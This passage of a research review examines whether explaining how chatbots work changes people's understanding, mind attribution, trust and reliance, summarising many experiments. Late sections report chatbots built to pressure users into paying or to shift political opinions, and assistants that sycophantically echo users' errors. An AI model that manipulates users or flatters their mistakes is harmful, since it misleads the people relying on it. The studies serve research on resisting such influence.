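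The study does provide another example of confidence rising without better scores. People who used the interactive page on language models raised their ratings of their own AI literacy from 3.56 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. The PDF readers' ratings rose by 0.15, and those of people without a tutorial by 0.08, which could be chance. The ratings covered much more than the test did, including using AI in everyday life, so they wouldn't necessarily rise with test scores. But if the study had only asked people to rate themselves, it would have reported success.

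Zhao and colleagues also tested everyone on the three topics they hadn't been assigned. After allowing for scores on their own topic, people who had no tutorial did significantly worse on the others than users of the interactive pages, which is some evidence that the pages taught a general way of thinking about AI's risks. Zhao and colleagues also infer that learning carried over wherever scores on assigned and unassigned topics did not differ significantly. But the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the scores were equal, which is also why the PatchLens comparison shouldn't be called a tie. Even if they were equal, people may already have known the answers.

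### When people have to explain it themselves

The illusion of explanatory depth is people's false sense that they could explain how something works. Psychologists have a standard test for it, which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil introduced in 2002 using everyday objects such as toilets and combination locks. People first learn a seven-point scale of understanding from sample explanations that would rate 1, 4 and 7. They rate how well they understand an object, write down how it works step by step, with each step causing the next, and then rate their understanding again. The second rating is usually lower, and the drop measures the illusion. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, one cause may be that people feel they already know whatever they could easily look up or ask an AI about.

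If asking people to explain how AI works also made them less sure of their opinions, it could change their views about AI without teaching them anything. Fernbach and colleagues (2013) reported in *Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding* that people who had to explain how a policy would work became less confident that they understood it and expressed more moderate opinions. The effect did not appear when people listed their reasons for favouring or opposing a policy.

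The first half of that finding has held up better than the second. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (Crawford and Ruscio, 2021) reports preregistered repeats of the experiments with 306, 405 and 343 people. People again said that they understood the policies less well after trying to explain them, but their opinions were as extreme as before. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an online record of attempts to repeat the study, lists a second failure from 2023 and no successes.

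The closest test on AI had much the same result. For *ChatGPT and the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* (2024), Elsayed and Verheyen asked 170 students outside computer science in spring 2023 to rate how well they understood ChatGPT, how likely they were to submit its text as their own work, and how acceptable they thought that was. Eighty then explained step by step how ChatGPT produces its answers, while the other 90 read a university's warning against using it.

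Before the exercise, students who thought they understood ChatGPT better were also more willing to submit its text, with a correlation of 0.40. Those who then wrote explanations lowered their ratings of their understanding, but their willingness to submit its text and their moral views didn't change. The students' average willingness was already low, at 2.90 out of 7, so it had limited room to fall.

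The students who read the warning became more confident that they understood ChatGPT, although the warning did not cover how the program works. Elsayed and Verheyen suggest that some students confused knowing about ChatGPT with knowing how it works. Around 36% of the written explanations described what it does or how to use it. One student wrote, "I ask it questions and it answers me". If learners confuse the two when they rate their understanding, almost any material about AI could make them feel better informed about how it works.

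*I think I get your point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier experiment that found the illusion among people without technical training who studied an AI system's predictions and an explanation of each one. In the version that Elsayed and Verheyen describe, participants played lenders and saw 16 loan requests with the system's risk estimates. After trying to describe how the system behaved in general, most rated their understanding lower than before. The explanations of individual predictions had apparently made them feel they understood the whole system.

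More recent work has looked at AI as a source of explanations. *Overconfidence without Understanding* reports an experiment in which 102 students predicted how well they could explain the answers to four questions, wrote their explanations and then judged them. Beforehand, some students got explanatory texts by asking a version of ChatGPT, some were given the same texts directly and others got nothing. Those who asked the chatbot overestimated themselves most, and their explanations were less accurate than those of students given the texts directly. In *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, a conference poster that appears to describe the same experiment, Aslanov (2025) also concludes that using ChatGPT magnifies the illusion. Many people probably learn about chatbots by asking one, so it would be useful to repeat the experiment with questions about how AI works.

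People who lower their ratings of their own understanding haven't necessarily found a specific gap in their knowledge. Meyers cites evidence that explaining one thing can make people less sure that they understand something else. Someone who struggles to explain a zip might then claim to know less about ChatGPT, without having thought about ChatGPT. Comparing people's ratings with a test of what they know would be more informative. Zohrabi and Johnson (2026), in *Mechanistic and Counterfactual Explanations in XAI*, plan to measure the illusion this way for explanations of AI decisions, and to check the quality of the decisions people then make.

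Teachers could use the writing exercise as part of a lesson. A learner who finishes a video and then tries to explain next-token prediction from memory would find out at once which steps they couldn't explain. Three of the video viewers in Cho and colleagues' study suggested adding quizzes or activities along the way.

### Weeks later, and with a different product

None of these experiments on explainers tested people again after the session. The climate researchers Ranney and Clark retested their school pupils after 34 days, and the same delay would be a demanding test for lessons on AI. As Lincroft and colleagues point out, learners go back to a chat window that displays none of what they were shown. Ordinary use lets people practise a new skill with a chatbot every day, but it gives them no reason to remember what a query or a key is.

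None of the experiments tested whether people could apply what they had learned to an agent, either. PatchLens teaches that a model can use only its trained numbers and the text in its prompt. This is true of the model, but the software around an agent keeps adding files, web pages and the results of commands to that text. A learner who remembers the lesson correctly might still wrongly conclude that an agent can't know what is in a file they never mentioned. Several students in the philosophy workshop doubted that the technique they were learning applied to their own questions, because the model they studied was not a chatbot-style assistant.

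Researchers could easily test this kind of transfer by describing a task for an agent, such as tidying a folder or booking a trip, and asking people what the agent would read, what it could change and where it might go wrong. They could then compare the answers of people who had used an explainer with those of people who had spent the same time on other material. A lesson could raise scores on a quiz about transformers without improving these predictions.

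## Whether knowing the mechanism lowers belief in a machine mind

Weizenbaum expected people who saw ELIZA's rules to stop imagining that the program understood them. Few researchers have tested whether explaining modern chatbots has this effect. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) notes that little research has directly examined what makes an AI system seem conscious. It considers only how systems behave, because ordinary users don't normally have information about what goes on inside them. Explanations of how AI works give users some of that information.

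### Why an explanation might work

In 2007 the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo published a theory of when people anthropomorphise, or attribute human traits to things that aren't human. People know more about being human than about being anything else, so they use that knowledge to make sense of unfamiliar things, and correct that first interpretation if they know something more relevant. They also anthropomorphise more when they need to explain or predict puzzling behaviour, and when they lack human company.

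An explanation of how a chatbot works could give people more relevant knowledge to reason from and make its behaviour less puzzling, but it can't make them less lonely. If the theory is right, a lesson on next-token prediction should have less effect on someone who talks to a chatbot for company than on someone who uses it to draft emails.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. Taking the physical stance means working from its materials and the laws of physics. Taking the design stance means assuming that it will do what it was designed to do. Taking the intentional stance means treating it as having beliefs and goals, and assuming that it will act sensibly on them. To predict a chess computer's next move, an engineer could in principle calculate every voltage, and a programmer could follow its program line by line. A human opponent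 has time for neither, and assumes that the computer wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen.

Dennett's account gives less reason to expect that explaining the mechanism will lower belief in a machine mind. On his account, people take the intentional stance, treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires, because this helps them predict what it will do. Learning how a transformer computes probabilities doesn't give them a better method. Nobody can work through billions of numbers by hand to predict how a chatbot will reply to a complaint about a bad day at work, but assuming that it wants to be helpful gives a good guess immediately. People who understand the mechanism may therefore keep talking about what the chatbot wants, though perhaps less literally.

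Fluent language may also create an impression that knowledge doesn't remove. *LLMorphism* (2026) suggests that people follow a rule of thumb that responsive language has a mind behind it, because until recently only people could hold an open-ended conversation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) compares this to pareidolia, the tendency to see faces in things that don't have them. Someone who knows that a plug socket isn't a face can still see one in it, without believing that the socket has feelings. An explainer could likewise change what people believe about a chatbot without changing how it seems to them.

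Learning the mechanism could make people and chatbots seem more alike. *LLMorphism* is mainly about people who come to see themselves as language models. Someone who learns that a chatbot predicts the next word may decide that humans do much the same. That would lower their view of human thought without changing their view of the chatbot.

### Machines, tools or companions

Chen and colleagues ran the most direct test with language models, a pair of experiments using three videos based on Dennett's stances. The first experiment, in November 2024, had 116 to 118 people in each group. The machine video explained next-word prediction with the unfinished sentence "My favorite summer activity is going to the...". In this example, attention picks out clues such as "summer", and the program then chooses among likely words such as "beach" and "mountains".

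The tool video described what language models are good for and gave tips on writing requests. The companion video called them "social and intelligent beings" and compared talking to one with talking to a close friend who truly cares. All three videos had the same narrator, a similar introduction and a passage on how models learn from large amounts of text. The companion video showed the model as a robot, and the other two showed it as a labelled box.

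The table gives the main results. Each rating is on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What people rated | Group | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 mental capacities | Companion video, 2.76 | All other groups, 2.40 |
| Cognitive capacities | Companion video, 5.00 | All other groups, 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities | Companion video, 2.15 | All other groups, 1.62 |
| Bodily capacities | Companion video, 1.14 | All other groups, 1.12 |
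| How human-like the models are | Companion video, 2.62 | All other groups, 2.15 |
| Trust in the models' results | Tool video, 4.77 | Companion video, 4.31 |
| Confidence in getting models to do what they want | Machine video, 5.15; tool video, 5.39 | No video, 4.70 |
| Overall feeling about the models | Machine video, 4.98 | No video, 4.48 |

Every difference in the table is statistically significant except the one for bodily capacities. The companion video's effect remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities it had mentioned, so its viewers were not just repeating what they had heard. The machine video did not change ratings of mental capacities, but it made viewers more positive about language models and more confident about using them. Their trust was between that of the tool and companion groups.

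Watching any of the videos also made people more confident in their ratings of the models' mental capacities (4.95, against 4.47 with no video), although the average rating was almost the same (2.51 against 2.44). Similarly, people in the studies of explainers and tutorials often felt better informed without scoring higher on a test.

### Could the experiment have missed an effect?

The groups were large enough to detect only a fairly big change. With 116 people in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference between them is about 0.13 standard deviations. Multiplying by 2.8, as in the PatchLens comparison, gives the smallest difference that the experiment would reliably detect:

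2.8 × √(2/116) ≈ 0.37 standard deviations

The published results imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.86 points, so this is about 0.3 points on the seven-point scale. The companion video raised ratings by 0.36 points. If the machine video had lowered them by half as much, an experiment of this size would have failed to detect the drop about two times in three.

Participants also had little belief in machine emotions to lose. Outside the companion group, the emotional ratings averaged 1.62 on a scale that starts at 1, so a fall of 0.3 would have been about half of the largest possible drop. Chen and colleagues grouped the capacities by how people's ratings varied together, and their "emotional" group also includes having thoughts, having intentions, holding beliefs, having free will and being self-aware. These five averaged 2.14, even with the companion viewers included. Most participants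 already thought language models had little capacity for intentions before anyone explained the mechanism to them.

The participants weren't typical of the American public. About 94% had at least a bachelor's degree, and only 8% used ChatGPT more than once or twice a week. The researchers had chosen people who knew little about AI, but educated people who rarely use chatbots may be less inclined than others to see a mind in them. An explainer might have more effect on people who start with a stronger belief that chatbots have minds.

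Cognitive ratings averaged about 4.5, so a floor effect can't explain why they didn't fall. But accurate teaching shouldn't lower all of them. One of the cognitive capacities is doing computations, and someone who has just learned how a model calculates probabilities has good reason to rate the model highly on it. The same person might become less willing to say that the model knows things, and the two changes would partly cancel out in an average. A one-point change on a single capacity moves the average of all 40 by only 0.025.

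The machine video's script may also have worked against the effect, because it explains the machine partly by comparing it with a human mind, which could have raised some ratings. It describes the first stage of word prediction as "context understanding". It also has viewers consider how they would finish the sentence about summer, then describes attention in language models as working similarly. "Paying attention" was one of the 40 capacities people later rated. The script also fits Dennett's physical stance poorly, because it describes the steps a program follows, which belong to the design stance.

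The companion video told viewers outright that language models understand people and show empathy. Viewers then had to rate the models based on their prior experience and "what you just learned in the video", so those who saw the companion video could answer many of the questions by applying what they had been told. The machine video never mentioned whether models have feelings or intentions, so its viewers had to draw their own conclusions. The experiment is good evidence that telling people a chatbot has a mind raises their ratings, but weaker evidence about whether arguing that it has no mind would lower them. A second version of the machine video, with an added statement that language models feel nothing, would show how much of the effect depends on telling viewers directly.

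Chen and colleagues also checked whether viewers had understood the machine video by asking them what the mechanism for using context is called, how models usually select the next word, whether models need a lot of data, and how they generate text. Three of the questions had four answer choices and the other was true or false, so someone guessing would get 1.25 of the four right on average. The researchers didn't exclude anyone for wrong answers, so the group's averages include any viewers who hadn't followed the explanation.

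Only the machine group answered these questions, so we can't tell how much the video taught them. Asking everyone the question about generating text would have been especially useful, because its wrong answers (copying text, using search engines and following complex rules) resemble the false beliefs in the Searchlight survey. If the machine group had done much better on it than the no-video group, we would know that the video had corrected people's mental model without changing their view of the machine's mind. As it is, some viewers may not have learned the mechanism.

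### The second experiment

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues showed the same videos to new participants, about 150 per group, and asked about ten of the original capacities. The companion video again raised the ratings. Across all groups, the average rating for cognitive capacities was lower than nine months earlier (5.22, down from 5.58), while the average for emotional capacities was about the same. The researchers suggest that people may have become more familiar with the technology. But they had selected the first sample by how much people said they knew about AI and the second by how often people used it, so the drop may instead reflect differences between the samples.

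Participants also answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta, some before rating the mental capacities and others afterwards. A quarter of Theta's answers were correct and consistent, and the rest were wrong, self-contradictory or both. Among companion viewers, those who answered the questions first gave lower cognitive ratings than those who answered them afterwards (5.41 against 5.83). The same was true of tool viewers (4.79 against 5.33). Seeing a chatbot make mistakes may lower people's opinion of its thinking more than an explanation does. This evidence is tentative because the effect was not significant across all four groups together.

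In every group, people's answers agreed with Theta's between 74% and 77% of the time. The machine video made a difference only when Theta contradicted itself. In one such answer, Theta told participants they could dive at the sunken city of Port Royal in Jamaica, then added that the government had banned all diving there. People who watched the machine video agreed with 87% of Theta's consistent answers and 57% of its contradictory ones, a gap of 30 percentage points. The gap for all participants was 23 points.

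This caution didn't make people more accurate in the experiment. The researchers made contradictions equally common in right and wrong answers, so noticing one didn't help participants tell whether an answer was right. They got about 45% of the questions right whether or not Theta contradicted itself. Outside the experiment, such caution would be useful if contradictions were more common in wrong answers.

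### Feelings, intelligence and advice

How much people rely on a chatbot seems to depend more on their beliefs about its intelligence than on their beliefs about its feelings. Chen and colleagues found that each extra point people gave systems like Theta on cognitive capacities was associated with about 18% higher odds of agreeing with Theta's answer. They found no clear relationship between reliance and ratings of emotional capacities.

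*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) examined the same relationship in 410 people. Participants first rated a language model's consciousness and other mental states, then made decisions that they could revise after seeing the model's advice. They took the advice more often if they thought the model more intelligent, but less often if they attributed more experience to it, meaning capacities such as emotion and consciousness. The results were strong evidence that people who see a chatbot as conscious are not more likely to follow its advice.

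An explanation that convinced people that chatbots feel nothing might therefore leave them just as willing to take a chatbot's advice. An explanation that lowered their opinion of the chatbot's reasoning would be more likely to make them cautious. But both studies compare people who already held different beliefs, and changing someone's belief may not produce the same difference in behaviour.

### Mechanistic descriptions of people

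Mechanistic descriptions can affect how people judge other humans. In experiments published in 2007, the philosopher Eddy Nahmias and two colleagues tested two descriptions of people whose decisions were entirely the result of earlier events. One explained the decisions by chemical reactions and neural processes, and the other by thoughts, desires and plans. Participants were less willing to say that the people had free will and were morally responsible when they read the neural version.

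Nahmias's later work suggests that this is because many readers take such descriptions to mean that a person's thoughts and desires don't affect what the person does. Someone who hears that a chatbot only computes probabilities might similarly conclude that it has nothing like a goal. That doesn't follow from the mechanism, but an explanation could still make people attribute less of a mind to the chatbot, even if their reasoning is poor.

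Nahmias's findings can be compared with those on chatbots only to a limited extent, because his participants judged freedom and responsibility, and nobody doubted that the people in the stories had minds. Their judgements had plenty of room to fall, whereas Chen and colleagues' participants saw little emotion or intention in language models to begin with. Comparing a neural description with a psychological one also can't show which of the two changed people's judgements. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by including a group that watched no video, and found that the difference in mind attribution came from the companion description.

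### What people mean when they call a chatbot conscious

In a 2024 survey by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, 67% of participants attributed some level of consciousness to ChatGPT. The survey is now mainly of historical interest because it concerned the ChatGPT of 2023, before chatbots commonly worked through long chains of reasoning or acted as agents. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, overstates the participants' answers by saying that most of them claimed ChatGPT was conscious.

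A newer study, *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), found much higher ratings than Chen and colleagues did. In it, 1,100 people in ten countries talked to a chatbot for about four minutes. The researchers told participants that it was a chatbot and instructed the chatbot not to pretend to be human. Afterwards, 75% of participants rated it as conscious, 78% as empathetic and 90% as intelligent, meaning they chose one of the top two points on a five-point scale.

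Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked people about a particular chatbot right after a conversation, while Chen and colleagues asked about language models in general. The newer study also included countries such as Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil, where people found the chatbot more human-like than people in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea did. People may also have understood the word "conscious" differently. After a smooth conversation, some might call the chatbot conscious because it seemed alert and responsive, without thinking that it had feelings.

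The participants' explanations support that reading. When Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked what made the chatbot seem human or not, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% how well it understood their point of view, and 23% its speed. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. In a second experiment, with 2,400 people in six countries, the researchers gave some participants a chatbot with a human name, a more casual style, varying reply times and a warmer manner. These changes made it seem 0.39 points more human-like on a five-point scale than the plainest version, but had no significant effect on how conscious people thought it was.

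The floor effect in Chen and colleagues' experiment may therefore depend on whom researchers ask, and when and how they ask. Researchers could instead show people an explainer, have them talk to a chatbot and then ask for ratings. This would leave more room for the ratings to fall and test whether the explainer still had an effect after a conversation.

Even a clear answer on a survey can mean different things. Peters lists ten attitudes that people might have when they say a chatbot is conscious. A company might imply it to attract customers without believing it. A survey participant might choose it because it seems to be the expected answer, and a member of an online fan community might say it out of loyalty. Others might be playing along as they would with a character in a story, or they might half believe it, fully believe it or be deluded.

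An explanation of the mechanism would affect these people differently. Someone who gives the expected answer might switch their answer from yes to no after a lecture on probabilities without changing their belief. Someone who enjoys pretending that a companion chatbot has feelings may already know that it doesn't, and so have no false belief to correct. Only people who half or fully believe that the chatbot is conscious have a belief that the explanation could change, and those with a delusion would be hard to persuade with any argument.

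Peters also points out that studies of AI consciousness have so far relied on what people say. A person might sincerely deny that a chatbot has feelings and still feel guilty after insulting it. Researchers could look for such reactions by asking people to insult a chatbot or abruptly end a conversation with it, then comparing how much people hesitate after watching an explainer or something else.

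### Knowing it is a machine and responding socially

People can treat a machine socially without believing it has a mind. *LLMorphism* cites a 2000 review by Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon, who concluded that people readily apply social rules to computers even when they know the computers are artificial. In one experiment they described, people rated a computer's performance more favourably when that computer asked for the rating than when they gave the rating elsewhere. People were polite to the plain desktop computers of the 1990s, so knowing about next-token prediction seems unlikely to stop them from thanking a chatbot.

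People who often use chatbots for emotional support can know something about how AI works and still respond to it socially. In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) studied 24 adults who turned to general-purpose AI for emotional support at least once a week. Over two weeks, the participants wrote 92 diary entries about their conversations and shared 75 chat transcripts, and each then gave an interview. One participant wrote of the AI that "it's there whenever I'm in trouble".

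These users could rely on the AI without mistaking it for a person. Most said it was easier to turn to than people because it raised fewer social and privacy concerns, an advantage that comes partly from its being a machine. Volpato and colleagues also found that detailed mental models of the AI and a sense of control over the conversation helped people trust it. For users like these, a good explainer might strengthen the relationship by making the AI seem more familiar and predictable.

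Talking with an AI could counteract an explanation of how it works. Volpato and colleagues observed that the AI's consistently personal, positive and persuasive language seemed to make users less likely to remember that it was a machine trained to converse in human language. Kadambi and colleagues found that a chatbot's warmth and its apparent grasp of the user's perspective predicted how close people felt to it. Users encounter these qualities in every reply, but they have to remember an explainer they watched weeks earlier.

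What people say about chatbots in general may therefore be a poor guide to what they feel while talking to one. Volpato and colleagues' study of emotional support can't show how common this difference is, because they recruited only people who already used AI in this way, most of them young and living in British cities. They also didn't compare people who had been taught how the technology works with people who hadn't.

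## Whether knowing the mechanism changes trust, reliance and resistance to persuasion

In the seven studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025), people who knew less about AI were usually more willing to use it. Many people expect the opposite. In an earlier online survey of 301 people, 64% had predicted that people who know more about AI would want to use it more. All 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company would have aimed new AI products at customers who know more.

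Most of the studies tested people's knowledge with 17 or 25 multiple-choice questions on where companies use AI, how it works, how to use it sensibly and what the law requires. The table shows five of them. The correlations are calculated from the published test statistics.

| People | Willingness to use AI | Change per extra correct answer | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | How much of four written assignments they would leave to a chatbot (1 to 5) | −0.05 | −0.23 |
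| 401 online workers | How often they had used five kinds of AI tool in six months (1 to 5) | −0.09 | −0.28 |
| 1,006 people representative of the US | Preference for AI over a human on five tasks (1 to 7) | −0.10 | −0.32 |
| 1,000 online participants | Agreement with four general statements about AI products (1 to 7) | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a human on 26 tasks (1 to 7) | −0.05 | −0.19 |

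In the representative sample, someone who got ten more questions right would be about one point less inclined towards AI. Knowledge accounts for about 10% of the variation in that study and only 0.5% in the study with the weakest link. The remaining evidence on general willingness compares 27 countries and is less relevant to ordinary users. Its literacy measure counts things like AI job titles and programming activity, which show how many specialists a country has, and its attitude survey dates from 2021, before ChatGPT.

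Tully and colleagues attribute the link to a sense that AI is magical. Someone who doesn't know how a program could predict whether a joke is funny may imagine that it has a sense of humour, and feel awe. Someone who knows about pattern-matching feels less awe and less desire to use the program. People with lower scores did agree more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". In the representative sample, this sense of magic accounted for only about 10 to 30% of the link. In the study with the weakest link, magic and awe together could account for half or all of it.

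The last study gives the idea better support. Half of its 1,006 participants considered tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece, and the other half tasks that don't, such as checking a news outlet's facts. With each extra correct answer, preference for AI fell by 0.12 points for the first kind of task and rose by 0.08 for the second. Knowledgeable people therefore don't simply dislike AI. In other studies, people who knew more about AI also thought it was more capable.

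### Would a lesson have the same effect?

None of these studies taught people about AI. Tully and colleagues measured what people already knew, because it is hard to raise AI literacy quickly, and they call for experiments that try. So far the link is only a correlation, and so is the role of seeing AI as magical. People who did well on the AI test also tended to do well on questions about history, biology, geography and literature. The link remained after the researchers controlled for general knowledge, gender, openness to technology and desire for independence, but it could still reflect some difference that nobody measured. Distrust of AI could also lead people to read more about its faults and so learn more about it.

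Even if knowledge causes the reluctance, a short lesson wouldn't cause much of it. Judging by the steepest slope in the table, someone who learned enough to answer three more questions would become at most 0.3 points less inclined towards AI on the seven-point scale. A lesson on next-token prediction might have a smaller effect, since it would help with only some of the questions. One result from actual teaching points in the opposite direction. Viewers of Chen and colleagues' machine video felt more positive about language models than people who watched no video. An explanation can make a tool seem less magical but also easier to use.

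The last study suggests that an explainer would make people less willing to let AI write an opinion piece and more willing to let it check facts, which an experiment could test. Such a result would not clearly be a success. Shanahan's argument is a reason to be cautious about using AI for tasks like checking facts, because a model on its own can't compare its words with the world.

### Less trust and better trust

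Whether a fall in trust is good depends on which answers people stop trusting. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable a system is, so that people accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones.

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. A group of users accepts 80% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. When they reject an answer, they work the question out themselves and are right half the time. They end up with 56 correct answers from the chatbot and 10 of their own, or 66 in total. One such group then takes a lesson that makes it more suspicious of everything, while another takes a lesson that teaches it to spot mistakes.

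| | Right answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | All answers accepted | Final number correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before either lesson | 56 | 24 | 80 | 66 |
| After a lesson in general suspicion | 42 | 18 | 60 | 62 |
| After a lesson in spotting mistakes | 56 | 4 | 60 | 76 |

Both lessons cut the number of chatbot answers people accept from 80 to 60, so they would look equally effective in a study that measured only that number. But the suspicious group does worse than before, because it has replaced answers that were right 70% of the time with guesses that are right 50% of the time. General suspicion improves accuracy only if people do better alone than the chatbot does.

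The research centre TRR 318 describes experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images with advice from an AI system, while the researchers gradually lowered the quality of that advice. Urging people to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to worsen it. Explanations of individual answers can instead make people too trusting. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations raised trust in right and wrong suggestions alike, whereas sources helped people accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones.

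### Lessons tested on right and wrong answers

Research on whether teaching people about AI changes how much they rely on it began before chatbots were common. In a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin, cited in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), a short text reduced overreliance by warning people that AI performs worse on unfamiliar data. Chiang and Yin tested lessons in machine learning in 2022. Such tutorials can reduce overreliance, but the effect varies with the task and the user, according to the review of earlier work in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026).

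Puppart and Aru tested a text about ChatGPT on 36 Estonian students in their final year of school. Everyone read a general introduction. Nineteen of them also read an explanation of ChatGPT as a statistical model that predicts the next token, along with its main limitations and advice on using it wisely. The students then worked on eight maths puzzles, each with a suggestion from ChatGPT, and half of the suggestions were wrong.

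In Puppart and Aru's study, students who read the longer text explaining how ChatGPT works accepted 49% of the wrong suggestions, against 56% in the other group, but this difference could easily be chance. They also accepted fewer of the right suggestions, 63% against 81%, a statistically significant difference. The gap between their acceptance of right and wrong suggestions was therefore 14 percentage points, compared with 25 in the other group. The text seems to have made students more suspicious of suggestions in general, although they felt better informed about how ChatGPT works.

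With so few students, the true effect could be quite different. The researchers dropped five people who read the longer text in under 30 seconds. They had no equivalent reason to drop people who rushed through the introduction, so the two groups may no longer have been alike. Since the lesson combined the mechanism with limitations and advice, it is unclear which part made the students suspicious.

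A longer lesson with practice had more encouraging results. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. Of these, 76 attended a two-hour workshop where they learned how language models produce text and why they make mistakes, and practised judging answers and improving prompts. Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information.

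Pupils who attended the workshop used 52% of the poor prompts and 74% of the good ones, compared with 67% and 79% among pupils who didn't attend. The gap was larger for poor prompts, but the test of whether the workshop affected the two kinds of prompt differently was inconclusive. Other measures give clearer evidence of better judgement. After using a poor prompt, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the other group, and they were better at telling whether the chatbot had answered correctly. Pupils who hadn't attended scored about four points lower out of 20 when they replaced a good prompt than when they kept it, while workshop pupils had no such drop.

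The workshop barely changed what pupils said about chatbots, including how much they trusted them, so a study that measured only trust would have missed its effects. But Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable, so the groups may have differed in ability from the start, and 27 workshop pupils missed the later session. The effects may also have come more from the practice than from the explanation.

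Teaching can also change the answers people get. Chatbots often agree with users who tell them what they think, and even a suitably suspicious user can fail to notice that a chatbot is repeating their own mistake. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), 60 people ranked items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. After training in AI literacy and prompting, the assistant gave them less advice that simply copied their own wrong rankings, but their errors still spread into the conversation in other ways.

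People may be able to learn when to be cautious with chatbots without a detailed account of how they work. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) tested 592 Australian adults without a university education, using a short animation and a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. On a five-point scale, intention to ask it riskier questions averaged 2.42 after the animation and 2.69 after the images, against 3.12 in the comparison group. Intention to ask less risky questions didn't change, though stated trust fell. People might not act on these intentions when they are worried about a symptom.

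### Ten answers instead of one

Showing people that a chatbot's answers vary might teach them about its randomness without a lesson. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, showed 19 people at a university both a single answer to a question and a set of ten answers that GPT-4 had produced from the same prompt. The researchers expected the ten answers to make the model seem less human and to stop people trusting it too much. They found no statistically significant change in either, though a study of 19 people could have detected only a large effect.

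Some participants took the ten answers as a reason to be more confident in the model. One said that similar answers made it seem "pretty reliable", and another thought that varied answers showed how much it knew. Agreement among the answers is weak evidence that they are correct, because all ten come from the same model and can share its mistakes. One question described three women and asked which of them had an elder brother. The correct answer was Clarissa, the youngest in a family with a brother. In the set of ten answers that Swoopes and colleagues print, eight begin by naming Keira, the oldest in her family, so a viewer who relied on the majority would have been confident in a wrong answer.

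### Playing the part of a language model

In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, a chatbot had less influence on people who had played a game in which they acted as a model in training than on people who had watched a video on the history of AI. The researchers recruited 313 American adults in December 2025 and analysed data from 274, of whom 141 played the game and 133 watched the video.

The game takes about 15 minutes. A score on the screen worsens when players choose badly, short notes explain ideas such as hallucination, and an AI tutor answers questions.

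After the lesson, people who played the game rated their AI literacy at 55.22 out of 70 on average, and people who watched the video rated theirs at 51.44. The difference is less than 0.4 points per question on a seven-point scale, and people often feel better informed without having learned more. Trust in AI fell by nearly the same amount in both groups, so the drop can't be attributed to the game's account of training. Fan and colleagues suggest that trust fell because both lessons discussed AI's limitations. But everyone in the study had a lesson, so they can't rule out that people just answered differently the second time.

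The chatbots then asked for a donation, pressed for money or promoted a hotel. Participants knew they could not lose real money, but the researchers asked them to act as if they could.

Players had 42% lower odds than viewers of going along with the chatbot. Odds compare the people who went along with those who didn't, so this isn't the same as 42% fewer people going along. About 32% of viewers gave money to the chatbot that pressed for it, which is odds of 0.32 to 0.68, or 0.48. Cutting those odds by 42% gives 0.28, or about 22% of people. The true reduction in odds could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 66%.

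The players' resistance wasn't clearly calibrated, since they were less likely than viewers to go along with the chatbot in all three situations, including the request for charity. There are some signs of finer judgement, as players who paid gave more to the charity than viewers ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the chatbot whose only goal was to get money ($43.18 against $60.82). But these averages leave out everyone who refused, so the differences may partly reflect who chose to pay.

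It is also unclear why the game worked. People who rated their own AI literacy higher were no harder to persuade, and neither were people who trusted AI less. Besides the lessons on tokens and training, players saw examples of manipulation, wrote persuasive messages about losing weight, and learned how a chatbot can use emotion and personal details. Within half an hour, a chatbot tried such techniques on them. The game may have worked by teaching people to recognise persuasion, in which case the lessons on tokens and training were unnecessary.

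### A warning without a mechanism

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports a much larger pair of experiments that tested a warning by itself. Before discussing politics with a chatbot, some people received a short paragraph warning that language models can sound confident while being wrong, that someone can instruct them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue. The paragraph didn't mention tokens, probabilities or training.

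In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans talked about housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The chatbot argued against each person's initial view, or for a randomly chosen side if the person was near the middle. Across both experiments, the warning cut the change in people's opinions by 48% (95% interval: 37% to 60%).

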